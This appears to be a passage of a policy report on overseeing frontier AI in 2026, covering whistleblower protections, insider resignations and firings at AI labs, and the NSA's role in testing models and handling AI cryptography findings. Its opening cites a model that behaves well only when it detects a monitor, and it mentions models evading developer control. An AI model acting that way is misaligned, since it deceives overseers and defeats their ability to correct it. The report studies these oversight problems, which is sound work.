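Most American whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. They would not cover an engineer who reported that a model had learned to behave well only when it detects a monitor, because no law forbids a company to build such a model. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from two groups that campaign for stronger protection, argue that this gap between what is dangerous and what is illegal is worst in AI because legislation lags so far behind the technology. They propose protecting any report of a danger to public health, safety or national security, whatever its cause. New York's general whistleblower law already does this for public health and safety.

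SB 53 protects reports of a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. It is uncertain whether the two OpenAI employees could have met that standard. They were describing poor monitoring, and the break-in that followed killed nobody, so they would have had to show reasonable cause to expect something far worse. It would have helped them that the law's list includes a model evading its developer's control.

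A stronger argument might have been that OpenAI was breaking its own rules. SB 53 makes a developer's published safety framework binding, so if OpenAI promised a certain kind of monitoring in its framework, failing to provide it would violate the law, and staff could safely report the failure. A vaguer framework gives employees less to report and outsiders less to enforce.

The federal bill uses a standard closer to the one Ganz and Koch want, but it also protects a report that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a policy analysis, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object that no other federal whistleblower law has this wording, that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that the employer could use any response as a defense. The wording does encourage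 staff to give the company a chance to fix the problem. But the bill already protects internal reports, and even an executive's answer that the tests must move fast could count as a response.

Safety staff may also have weaker legal protection because warning the company about dangers is their job. Some American courts have given less protection to "duty speech," meaning statements an employee makes as part of normal work. A developer could argue that a researcher who wrote an alarming evaluation was only doing their job. Ganz and Koch want laws to protect duty speech explicitly.

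### Testers who work for someone else

A researcher at an outside testing organization may see a developer report test results selectively or mislead a regulator. SB 53 would not protect a METR researcher who reported OpenAI, because the researcher is not OpenAI's employee. The federal bill covers independent contractors, which would probably include a freelancer whom OpenAI hires directly, but Gitau and colleagues point out that it would still miss the staff of evaluation groups, whose contracts are with their own organizations. Testers who work unpaid have an even weaker connection to the developer. Since testers' contracts usually require confidentiality, the people who best understand a danger technically may have the least legal protection for reporting it.

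The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies who reported fraud against shareholders. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law also protected employees of contractors. To avoid similar gaps at AI companies, Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also bar developers from retaliating through a tester's employer, for example by asking it to take the tester off a project.

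None of the American laws protects an insider who goes to the press. In their general guide, Ganz and Koch advise against asking for such protection, which they consider unprecedented in the United States. But in their analysis of the federal bill, written the same month with Gitau and Sayidali, they propose it for cases where reporting elsewhere has failed or the danger is imminent. The European directive already protects public disclosure in roughly those cases.

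### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until 2024, OpenAI used contracts to keep former staff quiet. Vox reported in May of that year that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and was ready to give up about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

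Altman said he had not known about the threat to shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from their promises. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also made staff give up their right to government rewards and seek the company's consent before contacting federal authorities.

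On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it concentrates on illegal acts, and they asked companies for four commitments:

- to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks
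- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support open criticism by staff
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed

OpenAI replied that it valued debate and already had an anonymous hotline. SB 53's internal channel and its ban on gagging contracts meet some of the letter's requests, but only for covered employees. No company is legally bound in the United States to honor the letter's last commitment.

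### Resignations and firings in 2026

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported an audience of more than 100 million overnight. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported his argument that the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure on it, though he did not accuse them of faking it. He also argued that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop.

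Unusually, senior people at his company agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him."

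Coxon's warnings alarmed members of Congress within three days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. On October 5 Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. According to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026), former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified, as did current staff of four companies, who stressed the benefits of their products and their focus on safety. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and in late September signed an agreement with voluntary steps for the companies.

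Coxon's warning contained no incident, model or document that an official could check. An official who had read Anthropic's publications would have learned little new from it about any particular system. Hubinger's reply was more informative because he admitted a weakness in work he was managing at the time.

David Robinson was closer to the evidence, having led the writing of the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches. Governments rely partly on these reports when they judge a model. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, after three and a half years at the company, he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves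 its safeguards, and that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models do, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), a blog post that relays TechCrunch's coverage. One of his examples was the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

Robinson's essay gives an official a reason to ask for the drafts behind the twelve reports, and someone to interview about them. The essay doesn't show that any report was wrong.

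Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once had access to it for work and could not get that access removed.

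OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. It said the researchers had repeatedly violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that it needs "a high degree of trust." Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. All three researchers say they shared no confidential information outside the company.

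| Insider | Claim | Audience | Can an outsider check it? | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI employees, before July | Newest models poorly monitored in testing | Executives | Yes, from the company's records | Tests had to move fast |
| Coxon | Companies racing toward disaster | Public, New York City Council | Hardly, since it is mostly a forecast | Anthropic's chief executive mostly agreed |
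| Robinson | Launch schedule leaves too little care | Public | Partly, from drafts and interviews | Practices keep improving |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang | Fired over safety work or outside contacts | Public, OpenAI's safety leadership | Only with the personnel files | Fired for mishandling sensitive information |

The public evidence is not enough to determine why OpenAI fired them. SB 53 probably would not have protected the conversations in either case, because it covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company, not to METR or Redwood. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information and gave him until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions. Whatever OpenAI's motive, remaining staff who don't know what conduct led to the firings have good reason to avoid outside safety groups altogether.

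### How often insiders expose wrongdoing

There have been too few cases in AI to measure how reliable insiders are, so the best figures come from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, more than the auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Ganz and Koch say whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud. Their figure resembles the results of surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which count tips from customers and suppliers and mostly concern people stealing from their employers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied companies deceiving outsiders, which is closer to a developer hiding a danger.

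"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that cheats the government and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Health care companies sell a great deal to the government, so their staff can often claim this reward. Health care differs in other ways, and it supplied only a small part of the sample, but a threefold difference is hard to explain without the reward.

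These percentages cover only frauds that came to light. The same economists later estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds become public, based on the unusual scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's former clients faced after the audit firm collapsed in 2002. If that held for the earlier sample, employees publicly exposed about 6% of all frauds (0.17 × 1/3), and perhaps 14% in health care. Both figures are rough, and the one for health care could be too low if rewards bring more frauds to light overall. They still suggest that employees publicly expose a small share of frauds, even where thousands of them were in a position to know.

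*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from published lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020, across 15 industries. Nearly all were insiders, and at least 90% understood the general scope of the wrongdoing. At least two-thirds first reported it within a year of discovering it. Half reported first to someone inside the organization, but more than 80% made their final report to someone outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats.

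The whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample appear honest and well informed, but they acknowledge that the sample can't show how often whistleblowers are right, because it includes only successful cases. Beri and Baker also warn that famous cases involve few anonymous reporters. The share in this sample was 13%, which is probably lower than usual.

Data from internal hotlines give a rough idea of how often insiders' reports are accurate. NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for thousands of employers, has found in recent years that employers confirm a little over 40% of the reports they investigate, and a smaller share of anonymous ones. The figure is probably low because employers are judging complaints about their own organizations. Most of the reports concern workplace conduct, and it is unknown whether a similar share of AI safety reports would prove accurate.

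### Ranbaxy

A correct and detailed report can still take years to produce a result. In 2004 Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, investigated the data the company had used to get its medicines approved. According to Katherine Eban's Fortune investigation *Dirty Medicine* (2013), his team concluded that Ranbaxy had invented or manipulated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. His boss presented the findings to directors, who did not act on them, and both men left the company.

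| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur writes to the FDA under a false name |
| February 2006 | FDA inspects one of the Indian plants |
| February 2007 | Federal agents search Ranbaxy's New Jersey offices |
| April 2007 | Thakur sues under the False Claims Act |
| September 2008 | FDA blocks imports of about 30 drugs from two plants |
| November 2011 | FDA lets Ranbaxy sell a generic version of Lipitor, a best-selling cholesterol drug |
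| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleads guilty to seven felonies; the company pays $500 million |

The import ban came three years after Thakur's first email, and the guilty plea nearly eight years after. Thakur received a reward of about $48 million. He sued more than a year after his first email, so the reward probably did not prompt him to send it, though it may have kept him cooperating through the long investigation.

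Patients kept taking the drugs while the FDA gathered evidence that would stand up in court. That evidence had to come from factories on another continent, and the agency usually told foreign plants when inspectors were coming. These obstacles explain the delay better than disbelief does, since inspectors went to a plant within six months.

An investigation that long would be useless for a frontier model, which may be obsolete within a year. The evidence may also disappear. Ranbaxy's false data survived in its files and in applications the FDA already held, but an AI developer can retire a model or delete logs within days. An agency that receives an insider's report should therefore order the developer to preserve the model and the logs before it decides whether the report is right.

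### Whether rewards breed false reports

The SEC runs the best-known reward program for whistleblowers. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties when their information leads to more than $1 million in sanctions. According to Beri and Baker, the program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They recommend paying AI whistleblowers a similar percentage.

In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received 24,980 tips and paid about $255 million to 47 people. From 2011 to the end of that year it received more than 100,000 tips and rewarded 444 people, or fewer than one for every 200 tips. Many useful tips earn no award because the penalty is too small or the SEC already knew, so the share of useful tips must be higher. But officials clearly read many tips for each case they win. The yearly total is also a poor measure of the public's honesty, since two people sent more than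 14,000 of the 2024 tips.

Critics fear that paying whistleblowers attracts false and malicious reports. British financial regulators made this objection in 2014, when they advised Parliament against such rewards. They also worried that staff might let wrongdoing grow to earn a larger reward, and they saw no evidence that rewards had brought in more or better reports.

The evidence since then mostly favors rewards. Dyck, Morse and Zingales had already found no sign that lawsuits in health care were more often frivolous than elsewhere. In 2021 Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied False Claims Act suits, using differences in how favorably federal appeals courts treated whistleblowers. Stronger incentives brought more suits, and the government joined and settled larger shares of them. If rewards mainly attracted weak claims, those shares would have fallen. But the Justice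 Department still joins fewer than a quarter of such suits, and the rest recover little on average. Some of those are weak, and the department lacks the staff to pursue others.

Rewards also work differently from the fines that make banks report too much. A bank pays for staying silent and nothing for a useless report. A whistleblower earns money only if the report leads to a penalty, and pays heavily for making it. The decision looks something like this:

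chance that the report succeeds × reward > expected cost of reporting

AI engineers who report dangers risk losing unusually large sums. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median yearly pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000, around half of it in shares. An engineer with two years' worth of unvested shares would lose about $560,000 by leaving. If the risk of losing them is 60%, in line with the rate of retaliation Beri and Baker found, the expected loss is about $336,000, before counting lost salary.

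SB 53 does not provide rewards for whistleblowers. If California added them on the SEC's terms, the law's maximum fine of $1 million would yield a reward of at most $300,000, and an engineer who thought only about money would stay silent even if certain to win. With a reward as large as Thakur's $48 million, a 1% chance of winning would be worth $480,000, so the same engineer could gain by filing a speculative report. A workable program for AI would need larger fines or a reward set separately from the fine, as well as a penalty for repeated baseless claims, such as the SEC's power since 2020 to bar people who keep filing frivolous claims for rewards.

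Money may matter less than this calculation suggests. Beri and Baker found at least a partly moral motive in 87% of their cases and a financial one in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. Whistleblowers have reason to present their motives favorably, and the study tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. If money does matter less, a reward would mainly compensate people who already want to speak out but can't afford to.

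### Pressures toward silence and toward alarm

Employees who own shares in an AI company have two financial reasons to stay silent. Leaving early forfeits their unvested shares, and a public scandal lowers the value of the rest, at a time when both Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). This is good evidence that he is sincere, which answers the common suspicion that AI warnings are advertising, but it is not evidence that his forecast is right.

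Besides losing money, a dismissed employee on a work visa may have to leave the country before a court hears the case. The federal bill does not address this. Many insiders also believe that their company is the most careful one and that harming it would help a worse competitor.

A fired researcher has a reason to describe a former employer harshly, and a company has a reason to call any critic disgruntled. Officials can mostly ignore these motives and check the facts, which is why Ganz and Koch want whistleblowers protected whatever their reasons for speaking.

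Strong prior beliefs make insider warnings harder to interpret in AI than in drug making or finance. Many people join safety teams because they already think AI could be catastrophic, and in July more than a thousand staff at leading companies signed a call to slow down. Suppose someone with such views would issue a general warning at 60% of dangerous companies and 40% of safe ones. The warning would raise an official's estimate that the company is dangerous only from 5% to about 7%. Suppose instead that the person gives the date of a test, the name of the system and the location of the logs, and that an insider would do this at 20% of dangerous companies and 1% of safe ones. The estimate would then rise from 5% to 51%. Officials who hear a general warning should therefore ask for such details, through a channel where giving them is legal.

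Judging by the fraud figures, the pressures toward silence are probably stronger overall. They also act on everyone at a company at once. If 50 people know about a danger and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, someone will report it 64% of the time. If a round of firings cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, that falls to 22%. When reports stop after firings, the company may be no safer than before, and officials should ask its staff directly.

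## Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies don't have to wait for a developer, a customer or an employee to speak up. The most important one for AI is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes for the United States and also protects the government's most secret networks. Agencies like the NSA collect information on foreign developers and on people who steal models, test models in secret, and pass findings to allies. The rules for each activity are different:

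| Activity | What the agency collects | Who may see it | Can the developer contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on foreign developers and thieves | Messages, network traffic, reports from human sources | Officials with clearance; the public only if the agency publishes a version | Rarely, because it usually doesn't know |
| Testing models on classified systems | Scores for hacking ability; flaws in the government's own networks | Officials with clearance; the developer "as appropriate" | There is no formal way |
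| Passing findings to allies | Selected conclusions, sometimes with the evidence | Allied agencies, which normally need permission to share them further | No |

### Spying on foreign developers and thieves

Chinese developers don't report to the US government, so American officials depend on spying to learn what an unreleased Chinese model can do or whether a Chinese company is running stolen weights. The NSA may target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one, but it generally needs a court order to target an American company's staff. It is therefore more likely to overhear a foreign hacker discussing stolen weights than to learn how an American developer supervises its own models.

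Intelligence agencies could help most by detecting the theft of model weights. A developer may not notice the theft, because a thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place. But the thief still has to move the files, store them and run them on expensive chips, and an agency already watching a foreign hacking group might see that before the developer does.

An intelligence agency that detects a theft may not warn the developer, because a warning could show the thieves that they are being watched. A developer that isn't told also can't correct a mistake. Anthropic may have been in this position in June over the suspected Chinese access to Mythos.

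### The distillation advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. CyberScoop lists the six companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and reports that the agencies counted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement."

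According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the companies allegedly sent requests by several routes to get around restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of engineers to share. The agencies wrote that the practice had begun by late 2024 and was "likely with Chinese government awareness."

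American developers can check most of this against their own records of accounts, payments and prompts, but not whether Beijing knew. Officials most need intelligence agencies for that claim, which is also the hardest for the agencies to prove in public without exposing a source.

Much of the rest may have come from the developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), which covers a White House accusation from April, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had blamed Chinese companies earlier in the year. Google had documented similar attempts on Gemini, and Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security. If the agencies relied mainly on these companies' records, the advisory does not independently confirm the companies' claims. The companies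 also benefit from the accusation, because it encourages action against cheaper rivals.

The next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own efforts. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It is right that distillation is common, but defending the technique doesn't answer the charge that these companies disguised their requests and broke the developers' terms of use.

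The advisory gives officials worried about dangerous models a reason to examine the six companies' products more closely, because a company can copy a model's skills without copying its safeguards. But someone has to test the copy to find out how dangerous it is. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation.

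### The NSA's classified benchmark

The executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the NSA a formal role in judging American models too. Under the order, several agencies build a classified benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks, for hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models," after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the order could have given this decision to a civilian body such as the Commerce Department, and expects the process to run as a classified intelligence function.

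The benchmark's tasks are secret because developers could otherwise train their models on them, and because some may describe attacks that still work. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from finding mistakes in the benchmark. If the tasks resemble one developer's training data more than another's, the scores will be biased without either company knowing.

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* explains that developers can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of being assessed. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote that they can't decline "the label" either. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate," so officials can also choose not to share them. It also contains the usual clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. By contrast, when the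 Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company could sue. A judge temporarily blocked part of the government's action, but an appeals court later sided with the Pentagon.

The NSA can only score a model that it can run. It can buy access to a released model like any other customer, but it can't test an unreleased one unless the developer provides it. So although developers can't decline the NSA's label, it will often come after the model is already on sale, when a warning is least useful.

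Formally, the label has no consequences for a developer, because the order rules out licensing. But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement resembles "a secret regulatory regime." VandeHei didn't name the models or identify his sources, but he approved of the arrangement, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. If he is right, a score that a developer may never see can delay its product.

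### "We want access to all the models"

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that access could mean using a model through the company's service, running it inside a government system, or trying it against classified networks. Kosiba named no companies and did not say whether any had provided an unreleased model.

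The NSA wants models for its own work as well as for judging their dangers. In April, Reuters (2026) relayed a report that the agency was using the first version of Mythos even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to Defense One's summary of a New York Times report, the NSA is using Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Parts of the agency then temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the June export controls, which the NSA had reportedly pushed for.

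An agency that uses a model every day learns things about it that no benchmark measures, such as how often it gives up on a task or ignores an instruction. But its staff also come to depend on the model, and an analyst who needs Mythos to do a job has a reason not to write a report that might lead to losing access to it.

### Open-weight models

The White House told major developers in early August that the official testing program does not include open-weight models. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's first choice, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

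Excluding open-weight models from voluntary testing before release seems backward. Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so testing before release matters most for open-weight models. The government can download and test one the day it comes out, and presumably will, but by then everyone else can download it too. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models and wouldn't volunteer them for testing, which is the strongest argument for the exclusion, but it is no reason to turn away an American developer that would volunteer its model.

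### What Mythos did to classified systems

Secret findings can change as people retell them, as happened with a test of Mythos on the government's own networks. On June 11, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, said that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Twelve days later, in AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed official said that Mythos had identified flaws in the systems but had not necessarily exploited them. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

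The difference is large, because finding a flaw is only the beginning of a break-in:

| What the model did | What it would tell an official |
|---|---|
| Listed flaws in a system's software | Little about unusual danger, since ordinary scanning tools find flaws in most large networks |
| Wrote a working attack on one of the flaws | The model could help a skilled attacker |
| Got in from outside, without a password | The model could replace a skilled attacker |
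| Reached secret files without setting off an alarm | The network's defenses would fail against it |

Warner's words suggest the third or fourth row, and the official's are compatible with the first. The official's milder account is probably closer to the truth, because the official was answering a reporter's question about this finding, while Warner, in a hearing about something else, was repeating from memory what a general had told him. But the official had a reason to play the finding down, because governments don't like to admit that a commercial product got into their secret networks.

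Neither version includes the details an official would need to settle the matter: how many systems the testers tried, whether Mythos started with inside access, as testers often arrange, and how other models did on the same networks. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the administration that month that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good." They were judging from ordinary software, not classified networks, but their objection still applies to a test of one model.

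Warner spoke on the day Amazon warned about Fable, a day before the government's order to Anthropic. There is no public sign that the remark influenced the order. But an official who believed that Mythos had broken into nearly every secret system would have been much more alarmed by a gap in the safeguards of Fable, its sister model, than one who had heard only that Mythos found some flaws. Giving every official who needed it the same written summary of the test would have removed this difference.

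### Sharing with allies

The NSA's closest partners are in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They make some of what they share public. In June their cyber agencies warned that AI could get past existing defenses within months, and told organizations to update old systems and restrict access to critical ones, according to The Brussels Times' *AI could bypass cybersecurity measures 'in a matter of months'* (2026). Satter (2026) reported for Reuters that CISA, one of the signatories, also cited AI when it cut the time American officials have to deal with serious flaws to three days. A joint statement like this may rest on evidence from only one country, so the other signatures may add less support than they seem to.

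Governments share the more sensitive findings in secret, as when Britain learned of a weakness in cryptography from the United States. The United States had learned of it from American developers, who told the NSA and CAISI between the summer and autumn of 2026 that their unreleased models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that protects encrypted data. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet.

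The NSA made its public announcement on Wednesday, December 2. On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the agency had heard of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. He wouldn't name them, and he said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA." The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment the same day, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

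Britain benefited from this arrangement in one respect, because it could tell its public within a day of the NSA's announcement that the danger was real but not immediate. Even cybersecurity experts struggled that week to judge how serious the threat was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Part of the confusion came from a different, theoretical attack on the newer, quantum-resistant standards, which Anthropic had published two days before the NSA's announcement. Whitehouse had seen something that the experts hadn't, so he could say that the two were unrelated.

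The NCSC had limited control over the finding because it came from the NSA. An agency that receives secret information from an ally normally needs permission to pass it on, so the NCSC could not tell British banks which algorithms to replace first. The NSA also decided when to share the finding and how much of it to share. As far as is publicly known, governments outside such alliances had only the NSA's announcement to rely on.

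A government's trust in a second-hand finding should depend on whether it can check it. A mathematical weakness is unusually easy to check, because an ally's mathematicians can try the method on a small example. A human source's claims are much harder to check. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American agencies believed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that they had based this belief almost entirely on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him and passed on his accounts, which filled almost 100 American reports and were false. Claims about a foreign developer's secret model will usually be hard to check, as Curveball's were.

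### An agency that attacks as well as defends

The NSA can warn people about a dangerous AI ability so that they can protect themselves, or it can use the ability against foreign governments, which works best if nobody else knows about it. These jobs overlap within the agency. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* describes the head of its cybersecurity directorate as an official whose staff both collect intelligence and defend networks. The NSA's *Research Overview* likewise presents its work on cryptologic mathematics as supporting both missions.

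The conflict is sharpest in cryptography, because a weakness that exposes American banks also exposes foreign ministries. According to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had complied. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for such work and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

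The NSA has a good defensive argument for this. Officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to decide who sees such findings and when. The NSA also published its warning sooner than the companies had expected, which an agency would not do if it only wanted to exploit a weakness.

But months passed between the companies' first private reports and that warning, and an agency carefully preparing a defense would have behaved much like one reading foreign messages while it still could. Outsiders can't tell which the agency was doing, and it may have been doing both. Cryptographers have reason to be suspicious because in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents, the government's standards body advised against using a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, since experts believed it contained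 a backdoor.

A pause also stops the flow of information, because a developer that stops looking for weaknesses has no new ones to report. The companies argued in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has a procedure for a similar choice about software. When an agency finds a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying and military use. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have at stake. The process began in secret around 2010, and the White House published its rules in 2017.

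An agency that finds a flaw in a product submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Nine other departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, then have five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board of their representatives decides. The decision depends on how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government tells the product's maker within seven business days where possible. If they keep it secret, they reconsider the decision every year.

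The NSA runs the secretariat of this process, which gives it some influence over the flow of cases. Little is public about the results. In the 2023 fiscal year the government told makers about 39 flaws, 10 of which it had kept in earlier years, but it did not publish how many it was still keeping. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That percentage is reassuring only if the flaws it kept were no more dangerous than those it disclosed, and the NSA has the strongest incentive to keep the most powerful ones.

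### EternalBlue and the Windows flaw of 2020

Two flaws in Microsoft Windows show both outcomes.

| | EternalBlue | The January 2020 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| What it allowed | Taking over a computer across a network | Making malicious software or websites look genuine |
| What the NSA did | Kept it, reportedly for more than five years | Reported it to Microsoft |
| How the public learned | Thieves published the attack tool in April 2017 | Microsoft released a fix and credited the NSA |
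| Known harm | Two worldwide attacks | Little |

EternalBlue was the NSA's name for a tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Former officials told The Washington Post that it had been extraordinarily useful for gathering intelligence and that some staff had worried about what would happen if it got out. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool. After learning of the theft, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

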